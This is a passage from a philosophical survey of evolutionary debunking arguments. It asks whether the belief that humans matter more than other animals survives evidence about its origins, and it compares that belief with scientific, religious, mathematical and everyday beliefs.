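She compares the second case to being asked whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing. You can answer if you know that one contains something fluffy and the other something sharp, but if you know nothing about the contents, you can't even say how likely a match is. A debunker who rules out all moral assumptions knows what is in the box of useful beliefs but has no idea what is in the other.

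Koon replies that we can learn we are unreliable about a subject without knowing anything about it. A child, Madeleine, hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on a television show and asks her father whether she would be able to tell if one was there. He says no. She now has good reason not to trust her guesses about these fields, though she has no idea what they are.

Madeleine's case involves someone who may know more than she does, and nobody can fill that role if all human moral beliefs are in doubt. Koon's better example is a roulette wheel where each pocket stands for a different set of beliefs about some subject. The sets contradict each other, so at most one can be entirely true. If the wheel is fair and has 45 pockets, your chance of landing on an entirely true set is at most 1 in 45, whatever the subject.

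Vavova discusses a similar case, in which someone draws one of 45 names from a hat to find out who the nineteenth American president was. She says we know this method is bad only because we already know that the draw has no connection with who was president. But Koon seems to be right about a fair wheel. We need to know only that the truth stays the same wherever the ball lands.

Whether evolution resembles a fair wheel is a separate question. Koon argues that small changes in our ancestors' circumstances could have given us very different moral instincts. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and dominated by males, while bonobos are much more peaceful and dominated by groups of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham's explanation is that chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food north of the Congo river, while bonobos, south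 of it, did not.

Koon admits that some instincts would have evolved almost anywhere, such as a mother's affection for her children and the tendency to see one's own pain as bad. The comparison with roulette therefore gives little reason to doubt that pain is bad, one of the beliefs that critics of speciesism most want to keep. These critics may still have to defend that belief against other debunking arguments.

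The human-priority belief is a mixed case, because a tendency to favour one's own kind might evolve in many social species but would produce different beliefs in each. If chimpanzees had evolved to think about morality, they might well have concluded that chimpanzees matter more than anyone else. If humans and these chimpanzees each believed that their own species matters more from everyone's point of view, at most one of them would be right. We can see this without assuming anything about what makes someone matter.

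A defender could reply that more intelligent individuals matter more. If so, each of these species would be right to rank itself above less intelligent animals and wrong only to rank itself above the other. But this reply relies on a moral assumption, so the defender can use it only if the rules allow such assumptions.

### Judging one moral belief by others

Vavova proposes a rule of thumb that the more ambitious a debunking argument is, the weaker it is likely to be. She illustrates it with three people who disagree with you about abortion. Anne agrees with you about other moral questions, Beth disagrees about many of them, and Clarisse, a psychopath, disagrees about all of them. Anne's disagreement should worry you most, because you share enough beliefs with her to take seriously the possibility that you are wrong.

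The argument against human priority challenges fairly few of our moral beliefs, so a critic can accept the first half of Vavova's dilemma, which allows us to rely on the others. The critic already relies on them when citing racism as evidence against tribalism, because we need other moral beliefs to count racist beliefs as moral mistakes.

Defenders of human priority may also appeal to their other moral beliefs. Someone might be as sure that a severely disabled baby matters more than a pig as they are that racism is wrong. But this belief looks like an instance of the intuition in doubt, so the critic can fairly ask them to set it aside. The critic must then do the same with any of their own beliefs that come from an equally suspect source. The beliefs that remain might support either side.

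Vavova's own example of successful debunking is the preference for job applicants with typically white names. Nearly everyone already agrees that race is not a qualification, so the pattern is enough to reveal a bias, without any explanation of how the bias evolved. The critic of human specialness lacks this kind of starting point, because people don't already agree that species is irrelevant to how much someone matters.

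Vavova concludes that evolutionary explanations are usually either unnecessary or too powerful. If we already think a distinction is arbitrary, we don't need an evolutionary explanation to show that it is. If we don't already think so, the explanation will probably threaten beliefs we want to keep, because we could explain those in the same way.

This is a serious problem for a critic who appeals only to evolution. But Vavova leaves out people who haven't made up their minds. Someone unsure whether putting humans first is arbitrary may have good reason to become more doubtful on learning that people's opinions of an animal tend to depend on whether they eat it.

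### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Koon describes the evidence from evolution as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well a person can judge other evidence. Suppose a doctor calculates a dose and then remembers that she has been awake for thirty hours. Her tiredness is a reason to doubt her calculation, even though it has nothing to do with how much of the drug the patient needs. Koon accepts calibrationism, the view that evidence of unreliability can remove the justification for a belief.

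Philosophers disagree about principles of this kind. Vavova notes that Thomas Kelly and Brian Weatherson reject them because they think evidence about how good your evidence is shouldn't change your view of the matter itself. This disagreement is awkward for the debunker, because supporters who apply the principle to itself may have to doubt it.

Machuca explains how a closely related view can undermine itself. On this view, when someone as capable and well informed as you disagrees with you, you should give their opinion as much weight as your own unless you have an independent reason not to. Some equally capable philosophers reject the view, so its supporters should become much less confident in it. But they then have less reason to defer to their opponents, so their confidence may return, and then they have to lower it again.

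A debunker who uses such a principle to undermine morality has the same problem. To persuade people to doubt their moral beliefs, the debunker has to be confident of a principle that gives its own supporters reason to doubt it.

The debunker could instead weigh the original evidence for a belief together with the evidence that we are unreliable. This avoids the loop, but it makes the argument less decisive. A tired doctor needn't doubt that two and two make four. Similarly, someone who finds it overwhelmingly clear that torturing people for fun is wrong might reasonably think the evolutionary evidence is too weak to change their mind.

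The human-priority belief is more vulnerable, because many people's original evidence for it is the intuition that humans matter more. Against them, the critic may not need a special rule about higher-order evidence. It is enough to show that the intuition is weaker evidence than it seemed, as with the friend who would have said "ace" whatever the card was.

The disputed principle matters more in arguments with philosophers such as Shelly Kagan, who have thought carefully about speciesism. To debunk their beliefs, the critic would have to claim that tribalism or self-interest has distorted their assessment of the arguments.

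### Starting from the opponent's assumptions

Another way for debunkers to escape the charge of self-defeat is to say that they never accepted the premises themselves. In a reduction to absurdity, you assume your opponent's view for the sake of argument and then derive a contradiction from it. Sterpetti, in *Are Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Really Self-Defeating?*, uses this method to answer Helen De Cruz and her co-authors. They object that if human reasoning is unreliable because it evolved, then so are evolutionary theory and the debunking arguments that rely on it. Sterpetti replies as follows:

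1. Suppose that scientific reasoning tracks the truth.
2. Then we can trust evolutionary theory, and also debunking arguments that rely on it.
3. But according to those arguments, scientific reasoning does not track the truth.
4. This contradicts the first step, so scientific reasoning does not track the truth.

He takes the idea from a dispute about mathematics. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states, roughly, that a consistent formal theory strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The philosopher Carlo Cellucci concludes from this that mathematics is not absolutely certain. Reuben Hersh, playing devil's advocate, objected that Gödel's theorem is itself part of mathematics, so if Cellucci is right, the theorem isn't absolutely certain either. Cellucci answered that he assumes only for the sake of argument that mathematics is certain. If it is, then so is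 the theorem, which shows that mathematics is not certain.

Cellucci's conclusion is modest. People who accept it can still trust mathematical proofs, including Gödel's, because a proof can be good evidence without being absolutely certain. Sterpetti needs a much stronger conclusion to support his third step. He argues that because we can't prove by absolutely reliable means that mathematics is true, we can't say that it is true, and that science therefore isn't true either. But a claim can be true and well supported even if we can't prove it with certainty.

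A reductio shows only that at least one of its assumptions is false, so De Cruz could keep the first step and reject the claim that evolution doesn't track the truth. Kyriacou also asks why we should trust Sterpetti's own reasoning if scientific reasoning doesn't track the truth.

Street uses her dilemma only to argue against realism, which she says leads to an absurd moral scepticism. Vavova replies that Street still has to show that this scepticism follows. If the argument also discredits realists' beliefs about what counts as a good reason, they have no standards left by which to conclude anything. Even if Street's argument succeeds, it would not show whether humans matter more than other animals.

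### Suspending judgment

When evolutionary arguments about our faculties turn out to be self-defeating or circular, Machuca suspects that reason itself is at fault. He argues that, by the standards most philosophers accept, suspending judgment about whether our faculties are reliable seems to be the only rational response. He doesn't claim that this response is correct, only that it is how he reacts to the arguments.

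Many philosophers think this kind of circularity is sometimes harmless. Michael Bergmann compares two people, Tom and Becky. A sceptical argument has persuaded Tom to doubt his senses, so evidence from his senses can't reassure him. Becky has no doubts about her senses and is only curious about how she came to trust them. Bergmann thinks she needn't worry if she finds that she came to trust them by relying on them. Machuca replies that this discovery might well make her start to doubt them. He also suspects that philosophers allow this circularity mainly to avoid scepticism, and he compares doing so to "waving a magic wand".

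He is right that disliking scepticism is not an argument against it. But any mind would face this circularity, whatever its origin, so we can't conclude anything about evolved minds in particular from it.

Suspending judgment about everything wouldn't help defenders of human priority, because they would also have to suspend judgment about whether humans matter more. They need to reject the critic's standards of reasoning while keeping their own intuition, and Bergmann's example suggests why this is difficult. When we judge fuel gauges and witnesses, we refuse to rely on evidence that we would have had whether or not a claim was true. Most of us, like Becky, have no particular reason to doubt this standard. But people who find the evidence about tribalism or meat-eating convincing are in Tom's position. They have a reason to doubt their intuition about humans, and they can't remove that doubt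 by consulting the intuition again.

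## Which kinds of belief an evolutionary origin can discredit

Critics who doubt that humans matter more than other animals, but still trust biology, should be able to say what else they would doubt on the same grounds. If their test discredited only a belief they already disliked, others would have little reason to accept it. The best-known attempt at a general test is the "Milvian Bridge", which Kyriacou criticises. We can assess it by applying it to beliefs unrelated to animals.

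In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths say that a kind of belief has such a bridge if beliefs of that kind helped our ancestors survive because they were true.

### From everyday perception to science

Wilkins and Griffiths think natural selection can favour both truth and usefulness, because getting things right may be how perception and memory increase fitness. They therefore think the common claim that selection favours usefulness instead of truth presents a false choice. They compare this to asking why some frogs that live beside loud, fast-running streams signal by waving a back leg instead of calling. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured waving because it is quiet or because other frogs can notice it despite the noise. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured waving for being noticeable or for increasing fitness, since being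 noticeable is how it increases fitness.

They add that the brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen. An organ that uses so much must have been useful, and they find it hard to see what the basic purpose of thinking could be other than finding out how things are. Organisms still make plenty of mistakes, partly because accuracy takes energy, but on this account they get as much relevant truth as their resources allow.

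Boucher (2020), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*, points out that this may not be very much. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, but hardly any sperm do. Boucher also discusses rats that John Garcia fed a distinctive food and then made ill with radiation. The rats avoided that flavour from then on, although the food was harmless. Like the jumpy mouse's alarm, this habit responds to the truth but may be wrong more often than right. A Milvian bridge therefore shows that our everyday beliefs respond to the facts, but not that most of those beliefs are true.

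Boucher proposes that we stop using evolution to justify common sense. We can begin by trusting our ordinary beliefs about tables and other people, as the philosopher G. E. Moore did, and then use evolution to explain why those beliefs fit the world so well. This order seems better because it avoids the circularity Park describes.

No one's ancestors survived by understanding calculus or quantum physics, so scientific theories need an indirect justification. Wilkins and Griffiths offer one in two stages. Our everyday abilities are good enough for us to discover some of their faults, such as visual illusions and common errors of reasoning, and to develop methods that correct them. Scientists then use those methods to support their theories, with data and arguments that other people can examine. The physicist Arthur Eddington found in this way that his writing table was mostly empty space,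 although it looked solid. He needed good reasons for each method he used, and those reasons ultimately had to satisfy ordinary scrutiny, but he didn't need an instinct for physics.

### Where the route to science is weakest

Evidence rarely leaves scientists with only one possible theory. In one kind of radioactive decay, for example, some energy seemed to go missing. Physicists explained this by proposing that each decay released a neutrino, a particle nobody had observed. Two or three neutrinos would also have explained the missing energy, but one was simpler. Graber and Golemon (2019), in *Plantinga Redux*, use cases like this to argue that scientists rely on simplicity to choose between theories, and that evolution can't explain why this should lead them to the truth.

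They consider several possible origins for the preference for simple explanations. Simple explanations may take less energy to think about, in which case it would be luck if they were also more likely to be true. Or the preference may have helped our ancestors understand one another. For example, someone who gets up to find food is probably hungry rather than carrying out a complicated calculation. But it isn't obvious why a method that works for guessing people's motives should also work for explaining particles. Scientists can't have acquired the preference by noticing that it picked out true theories, because it goes back at least to Aristotle, whose physics was not even approximately true.

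Graber and Golemon say that if simplicity has nothing to do with truth, scientists who rely on it are like people who choose theories with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. They conclude that people who think our best theories are approximately true may have to give up the view that humans have a purely natural origin. This argument resembles Plantinga's, but it casts doubt on one method of choosing theories instead of on our mental faculties in general. They describe the project as exploratory and don't commit themselves to the conclusion.

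The philosopher de Ray objects that scientists who appeal to simplicity may really be asking whether a theory fits with what they already believe. His own target is the more basic belief that facts generally have explanations. Scientists infer that a theory is true because it would best explain the evidence, and de Ray argues that this makes sense only if that belief is true. He thinks we hold it because of an innate intuition, which would have served our ancestors just as well if it had been false.

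Golemon and Graber (2021), in *On the Difficulty of the Evolutionary Debunking of Scientific Realism*, reply that we have other grounds for this belief, since we have found explanations for most of the facts we have looked into. They admit that this seems circular, because we found those explanations using the same kind of inference. They also point out that people constantly rely on this kind of inference in everyday life. A hunter who sees fresh tracks infers that a deer has passed, and hunters who were usually wrong about this would have gone hungry. In their view, an argument against science has to be broad enough to threaten it, but not so broad that it leaves successful everyday behaviour unexplained.

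They think their own argument achieves this, and they extend it to every quality scientists look for in a theory besides fit with the evidence. But if we can reason well about tracks and weather, and not just other people's motives, our standards for a good explanation are less specialised than their argument requires. They also concentrate on where the preference for simplicity came from. Scientists may have inherited it from Aristotle but now have better reasons to keep it, because they can test the predictions of the theories it led them to choose. A determined sceptic will say that judging the results of these tests also requires a preference for simple explanations, since some more complicated hypothesis will always fit the same results.

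The indirect route is therefore least secure where theories go furthest beyond what we can observe. Wilkins accepted such a limit in his blog post *Travel Diary 11* (2009). He told a commenter that the argument supports at best a form of structural realism, the view that successful theories get the structure of the world right, even if they are wrong about what it is made of. His example was the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the universe but still discovered that there were orbits, "just the wrong orbits".

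Biologists also use simplicity, for example when they work out how species are related. But a critic of human priority needs only fairly modest scientific findings, such as that humans and other animals share ancestors, and experimental results on how people judge animals. Doubts about unobservable particles would do little to undermine these findings.

### Religious belief

Many people see or hear signs of another mind where there is none, as when they take a creak in the house for a burglar. According to one influential theory, our ancestors evolved a "hypersensitive agency detection device" because it was safer to mistake the wind for a predator than the reverse. The same tendency might lead people to see invisible agents behind storms and illnesses. If so, Wilkins and Griffiths say, people believe in gods for the same reason that birds sometimes mistake a harmless bird for a hawk.

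The evidence for this theory is mixed. Launonen and Visala report in *Milvian Bridges in Science, Religion, and Theology* that a 2019 paper by Maij and colleagues provides some evidence against it. Justin Barrett, the theory's main architect, thinks the device rarely creates belief in gods by itself, but helps to spread such beliefs and keep them alive. For example, a Christian may see an answered prayer in an event that would mean nothing to somebody else. The philosopher Taylor Davis also objects that the ability to think about other minds may be necessary for belief in gods without making such belief more likely.

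According to other theories, religion spread because it held groups together. Expensive rituals show that people are committed to their community, and people who think a god is watching may cheat less. On these accounts, too, religion would have been just as useful if there were no gods. Launonen and Visala observe that Wilkins and Griffiths's argument therefore doesn't depend on agency detection. But it does depend on some explanation of this kind being right. If researchers abandon one theory after another, the critic can only predict that the correct theory won't mention a god either.

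A religious believer can reply that a god may have used such a mechanism to make people aware of him. Launonen and Visala note that Christian theologians generally think God's providence affects what people come to believe. If so, it was no accident that the mechanism led people to believe in God. But we would already have to believe in such a god to accept this, and the same mechanism presumably also led people to believe in forest spirits. Launonen and Visala also admit that it is hard to explain why a god would leave belief so unevenly distributed. Most people in Thailand, for example, are Buddhists who don't believe in a creator. Belief in God could therefore be true despite its evolutionary origin, but the reply gives no new reason for confidence to someone who believed only because God's presence seemed obvious.

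Believers may also have an indirect route, like the one from everyday perception to physics. Visala argued for this possibility in earlier work with Jonathan Jong. They compared religious belief to the chemist August Kekulé's discovery of the structure of benzene. Kekulé got the idea from a dream about a snake that caught its own tail. Dreams are not evidence in chemistry, but experiments later confirmed the structure. Similarly, if philosophical or historical arguments for God are good, it doesn't matter whether agency detection first gave people the idea of God.

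Davis accepts this in principle, but points out that most believers know of no such arguments and learned their religion from the people around them. Most of us learned our science the same way, and Helen De Cruz objects in *Is the spell broken?* that a long cultural evolution has shaped both religious and scientific ideas. Davis answers that scientific ideas tend to survive if they make accurate predictions, while religious ideas survive if they make people cooperate. This would explain why children in India and the United States both learn that the earth goes round the sun, whereas belief in karma is much more common in India. It would also explain why Christianity became popular in the Philippines only after the Spanish colonised the islands.

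Launonen and Visala think this comparison is unfair, because it sets the beliefs of expert scientists against those of ordinary worshippers. Theologians also examine arguments, and they sometimes agree across traditions, as when Greek and Hindu thinkers both argued from the order of nature to a supernatural source. Launonen and Visala also cite a review of more than 1,400 scholarly publications on the death and resurrection of Jesus, about 75 per cent of which favoured some argument that his tomb was empty. But many people who write about this subject presumably believed in the resurrection before they studied it. Launonen and Visala say that a strong case would have to show that evidence plays a larger part in conversions to Christianity than in conversions away from it.

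Religious beliefs therefore have no direct bridge, and it is doubtful whether they have an indirect one. To settle that, we have to examine the arguments for those beliefs.

### Ordinary objects

Some philosophers doubt even everyday perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there are trees. They accept that there are tiny particles "arranged tree-wise", but deny that the particles make up a further thing, a tree. Bagwell (2021), in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking*, sets out an evolutionary argument for doubting belief in such objects. On this argument, we evolved to see a tree whenever particles are arranged tree-wise, and would see one whether or not there really was a tree, so our experience gives us no reason to believe in trees.

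Street suggests the natural answer that ancestors who could detect predators lived longer. The debunker can reply that particles arranged tiger-wise are just as dangerous as a tiger. Our ancestors had to know where the danger was, but it made no difference to their survival whether the dangerous particles composed a single object.

Bagwell argues that this debunking argument defeats itself, though he doesn't try to show that there are trees. Biologists say that finches on one Galápagos island have large beaks because birds with larger beaks could crack the thick-shelled seeds there and so had more young. They infer from the resemblance between island and mainland finches that the two share ancestors. Finches, beaks, seeds and islands are all ordinary objects. Someone who stops believing in ordinary objects loses the evidence for evolution and most of what the theory is about, and so has no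 reason to think that evolution shaped our perception.

The debunker may try to avoid this by translating biology into statements about particles. "There is a finch" would then be strictly false but nearly as good as true, because there are particles arranged finch-wise. Bagwell replies that the translated theory would be less general and so would explain less. Biologists say that a helpful inherited variation tends to spread, whether it is a thicker beak or a deeper root. Beaks and roots have little in common as arrangements of particles, so describing each arrangement would miss the pattern they share. The debunker could say that "arranged finch-wise" is just as general as "finch", but it is hard to see how anyone could pick out those arrangements without already using the idea of a finch.

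The human-priority belief is different, because biologists make no use of it in their theories.

### Mathematics

Simple arithmetic seems to have as good a bridge from survival to truth as perception does, at least for the belief that counting and adding will give the right answer about lions. Anyone chased by the three lions in Joyce's example needs to count them correctly. But the bridge doesn't clearly support the further belief, held by many philosophers of mathematics, that numbers are real things outside space and time, because, as Clarke-Doane replies, we can describe the danger without assuming that numbers exist.

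Most mathematical truths, such as the fact that there is no largest prime number, had no direct bearing on our ancestors' survival. Mathematicians know this one because they can prove it, in steps that people can check one at a time. Wilkins and Griffiths argue similarly that evolution didn't give us methods such as calculus, but that we can justify them using abilities it did give us. Calculus also helps physicists make predictions, which is more evidence that it works. Philosophers disagree about whether this success is evidence that mathematical objects exist, or only that it is useful to reason as if they did.

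The critic of human priority doesn't have to settle what numbers are. The experiments on meat-eaters rely on averages and correlations, but these can describe the participants correctly whatever the answer is.

### The three versions of human specialness

The belief that humans have unique capacities is like other factual beliefs about animals. Our ancestors had some reason to be right about what animals could do, and where vanity or self-interest misled people, researchers can correct the mistake. Many scientists used to think that only humans made tools. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees in Tanzania strip the leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites, and people had to give up the claim or make it more precise.

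Researchers may share the bias they are trying to correct. They can design tests that suit humans, or define "language" more strictly each time an animal seems to learn some. But other researchers can point this out and design a fairer test. An evolutionary explanation of why people believe a claim about human capacities is therefore a good reason to test the claim, but gives little reason to reject it once someone has tested it.

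Experiments can't do the same for the human-priority belief. They can show that a pig feels pain, and perhaps how much, but not how much weight that pain should have compared with an equal human pain. Wilkins and Griffiths find no bridge for moral beliefs in general, because none of the leading explanations of morality involves our ancestors benefiting from detecting objective moral facts. Like Kahane, they accept that this is no problem for people who don't think moral truth depends on such facts.

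An indirect route would have to go through moral reasoning, such as looking for inconsistencies in our judgments, imagining ourselves in another's place, and asking whether we would accept the same reasoning from someone who favoured their own race. Noah McKay doubts that this helps. In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (2023), he argues, like Street, that moral reflection isn't independent of the evolutionary influences it is supposed to correct. If he is right, this problem affects critics of speciesism as much as its defenders. Otherwise, whether the belief that humans are special is justified depends on how good the arguments for it are.

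Agreement between cultures is good evidence for a belief only when people reach that belief independently and have no common motive for error. This limits how much Davis's point about such agreement helps the defender. The belief that humans come first does appear to be much more widespread than belief in karma, but nearly every society has used animals for food or labour, so people would have had an interest in ranking animals lower even if they were wrong to do so.

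Whether the belief that humans have a cosmic purpose is justified depends mostly on whether religious belief is justified. Somebody who has good independent reasons to believe in a creator with a special interest in humans also has good reasons to believe that humans have a cosmic purpose. Some versions of the belief also include factual claims that we can test. For example, some people say that humans are special because a god created them separately from other animals. The evidence that we share ancestors with apes is a rebutting defeater for this claim, meaning that it is evidence that the claim is false, regardless of why people came to believe it.

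### When a critic can dismiss a belief by its origin

These cases suggest that a critic can fairly use the origin of a belief to dismiss it if five conditions hold:

- The proposed origin explains why people hold the belief now, and there is good evidence for that explanation. A plausible story about prehistory isn't enough.
- The belief would have spread just as well if it had been false, as belief in watchful gods might have and belief in tigers would not.
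- People have no good independent support for it, such as an experiment, a proof or a sound argument that doesn't rely on the original intuition.
- The critic can give up the belief without losing the evidence for the explanation. People who doubt that there are finches can't do this.
- The critic is willing to apply the same standard to other beliefs, including the moral beliefs that make animals seem important in the first place.

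Most of these conditions can be partly met. When they are, people should be less confident in the belief, but they don't necessarily have to give it up.

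## Whether humans still come first once the intuition is discounted

The evidence about group loyalty and meat-eating might persuade someone to give no weight to the feeling that humans matter more than other animals. They would still need a reason to think that a pig's pain matters as much as an equal human pain. The belief that similar interests count equally has a history too, which may be no more respectable. Philosophers have also offered arguments for putting humans first that are meant not to rely on this feeling.

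### Does the doubt spread to concern for animals?

The belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest to explain by natural selection, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. Critics of speciesism would struggle to make their case without it. Kahane therefore doubts that anyone can use evolution to discredit moral beliefs one at a time. He thinks evolutionary arguments discredit either none of our moral beliefs or very many of them, perhaps all. Any beliefs left would probably be stranger than any existing moral theory and, he suspects, "more Nietzsche than Singer".

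Kahane also denies that we can rescue our concern for others by extending it. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his grass is nothing special, and that if he should count any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if it is pointless to count the grass in one backyard, it is pointless to count the rest. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for family and friends, widening that concern to include strangers and pigs doesn't make it more reasonable.

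The comparison is a little unfair, because we already know that counting grass is pointless, whereas a debunking argument wouldn't show that caring about people is pointless. But Kahane is right that the critic needs some other reason to trust that concern. The defender of human priority needs one too, because believing that human pain matters more than a pig's requires believing that human pain matters. If the doubt extends to that concern, it undermines both beliefs, and humans don't come first.

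### Impartial concern as a product of reason

Peter Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have tried to limit how far this doubt extends. They start from a problem that troubled the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Reason seemed to him to support both egoism, the principle that we should do whatever is best for ourselves, and universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally, but the two often conflict.

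De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution helps to settle the conflict in favour of impartiality. Natural selection would have favoured people who looked after themselves and their relatives, so we have reason to distrust principles that say we should do so. It would not have favoured people who made sacrifices for strangers, so we are more likely to have arrived at universal benevolence by reasoning, which selection favoured because it is useful for so much else.

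The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that selection wouldn't produce egoism either. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane said he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, but not for one brother, because he shared on average half his genes with a brother and an eighth with a cousin. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that egoism is not exactly what evolution would favour, but point out that looking after yourself usually helps you to have descendants, while helping strangers at your own expense usually doesn't. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

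Crisp (2025) has moved closer to their view in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from their article. He now doubts that self-interest is a rational basis for action, partly because he is less sure that there is a lasting self to benefit. He still thinks people can defend special concern for their children, since most would say on reflection that they owe their own children more.

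Human priority gets a mixed result on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's test. People who put humans first usually think that every human counts, including strangers on other continents. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured that view, so this part of their outlook does about as well on the test as universal benevolence. But ranking animals lower might have benefited our ancestors.

But this test is weak, because a belief can be bad for reproduction and still have nothing to do with reason. Some religious orders require celibacy, for example, and few utilitarians would take this as a sign of rational insight. In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) argues that benevolence is open to debunking as well. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) warns against "comforting just not so stories", in which philosophers confidently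 claim that evolution can't explain a belief they favor.

Kahane's main objection is that universal benevolence is empty by itself. It tells us to count everyone's good equally but not what is good for anyone, so we can't use it until we add a belief such as that suffering is bad. He then presents de Lazari-Radek and Singer with a dilemma:

- *An evolutionary origin discredits a belief.* Then we should give up partiality, but also the belief that suffering is bad, which has an even more obvious evolutionary explanation.
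- *We may keep a belief with such an origin if it still seems right on reflection.* Then we may keep the belief that suffering is bad, but other people may keep their partiality.

*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes the same complaint, calling the strategy "unstable in both directions".

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied in advance that if evolution casts doubt on every theory of what is good for us, no theory gains an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that someone has brainwashed them all, they should doubt that he is great at all, not just go back to their disagreement. Another possible reply is that we know pain is bad because we feel it. Kahane answers that we may know what pain is like by feeling it, but the claim that everyone has an objective reason to prevent it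 goes further.

Kahane's argument seems to succeed against anyone who objects to a belief only because it evolved. But a critic of human priority can object instead that people's opinions of an animal tend to depend on how they use it, which is a reason to distrust even their careful reflection about animals. There is no similar evidence that self-interest leads people to think suffering is bad in general. The critic can therefore doubt that humans come first and still believe that suffering is bad, although this argument depends on how strong the psychological evidence is.

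### Huemer's stars

Jaquet considers a version of the objection that doesn't mention pain. He distrusts tribalism because it evolved and has produced many false beliefs. According to this objection, our whole moral sense may also have evolved, and it must also have produced many false beliefs, since people disagree so much about ethics.

He replies that we may not have a separate moral sense. Moral thinking may be just one use of a general ability to reason, as the philosopher Michael Huemer believes. Huemer compares this ability to eyesight, which was useful to our ancestors for seeing things on earth but also let them see stars, which they didn't need to see. Similarly, intelligence was useful to our ancestors, and once they had it they could also grasp truths that were of no use to them, including moral ones.

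Jaquet says we overestimate moral disagreement because people spend their time discussing the controversial questions. There is more disagreement in ethics than about things we can observe, but no more than in other branches of philosophy. He thinks this is a reason to be careful with moral intuitions, but not to give them all up.

The comparison with stars leaves out the hardest part, which is explaining how we come to know moral truths. We know how starlight reaches the eye, but nobody has a similar account for moral truths. Huemer thinks we grasp them as we grasp truths of arithmetic, but a sceptic about morality would deny this. And if reason does reveal moral truths, a defender of human priority may claim that one of them is that humans come first.

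Jaquet claims only that the evidence against our moral beliefs as a whole is weaker than the evidence against human priority. He doesn't try to prove Huemer right. He adds in a note that human priority is itself a moral belief, so anything that counts against moral beliefs in general also counts against it, and the influence of tribalism is a further problem. This is a good answer to someone who hopes to save human priority by casting doubt on all of ethics, but it is less useful against someone who doubts that tribalism causes the belief.

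### The line at sentience

Shelly Kagan raises a different kind of objection. He points out that Singer also relies on intuition when he draws a line between creatures that can feel and things that can't. If Singer may rely on that intuition, Kagan argues, a speciesist may equally rely on the intuition that it matters whether a pain belongs to a human.

Hopster replies that Singer's principle of equal consideration fits values we already hold, such as fairness and non-discrimination. This doesn't settle the matter, because fairness requires us to treat like cases alike, and the speciesist says that a human's pain and a pig's pain are not alike. Hopster's better reply is that a racist or sexist could equally say that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. Kagan answers that racists rely on false factual claims, while speciesists needn't. But a racist who gave up the factual claims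 and kept the intuition would still be wrong, so the speciesist has to explain why species is different from race.

Drawing the line at sentience is also less of a problem for Singer than Kagan suggests. Speciesists accept that line too, since hardly anyone worries about the welfare of plants. The line is certainly convenient, because even vegans have to eat plants. But if someone debunked it, we would have a reason to reconsider whether plants matter, which wouldn't make sentient animals matter any less.

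Jaquet believes that losing an intuition has a larger effect in ethics than it would elsewhere, because moral philosophers try to make their intuitions consistent. When two conflict and one turns out to be unjustified, the other gains support. He mentions two intuitions that conflict with the one that humans come first. One is that we shouldn't treat peaceful, intelligent aliens the way we treat animals. The other is that merely biological properties, such as skin colour, don't affect how much consideration someone is owed. With the intuition that humans come first discounted, he provisionally concludes that speciesism is wrong.

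The intuition about aliens gives him less support than he needs. Someone may think aliens deserve better treatment because they are intelligent, a reason that doesn't extend to pigs. The intuition about biological properties is more relevant and does make equal consideration more plausible. But many people who are certain that skin colour is irrelevant feel no such certainty about species. They will still want to know whether there is a good argument for putting humans first.

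### Rationality, language and the humans who lack them

The usual argument is that humans count for more because they can reason, speak, act morally or shape their own lives. Jaquet objects that babies and some people with severe disabilities can't do these things. He also finds it hard to see why the ability to do them should affect how much other interests matter. A newborn baby has no interest in freedom of speech, but we don't discount its pain for that reason.

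A philosopher may accept that humans without these abilities count for less. Jeff McMahan, who rejects speciesism, thinks that some humans count for less than others. This view seems independent of the discredited intuition, since most people find it shocking. But it doesn't support human priority, because it implies that some animals count for as much as some humans.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson tries to justify priority for all humans. She argues that a toddler who can't learn to speak suffers a greater loss than a parrot with the same linguistic ability, because a human life depends on language and a parrot's does not. This is a good reason to do more for the toddler, but only because the toddler has more at stake. It doesn't support the human-priority belief, which is about cases where the stakes are equal.

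Jaquet suspects that most people mention rationality only after they have decided to put humans first. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025), Jaquet imagines glasses that make every rational and self-aware individual glow. If people used species only as a rough guide to these abilities, they would buy the glasses and start treating humans who didn't glow as they now treat animals. Almost nobody would do this. So for most people the appeal to rationality seems to be a rationalization, though not for a philosopher who would be willing to treat individuals according to whether they glow.

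Figdor, in *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, argues that no mental ability could give humans a higher moral status. She borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which is admiration for what someone can do, and recognition respect, which we owe someone whatever their merits. We admire an eagle's eyesight and a dog's sense of smell, but we don't think these give the animal a higher moral status. We also admire geniuses without thinking their interests count for more than other people's. Figdor sees no reason to treat human thought differently.

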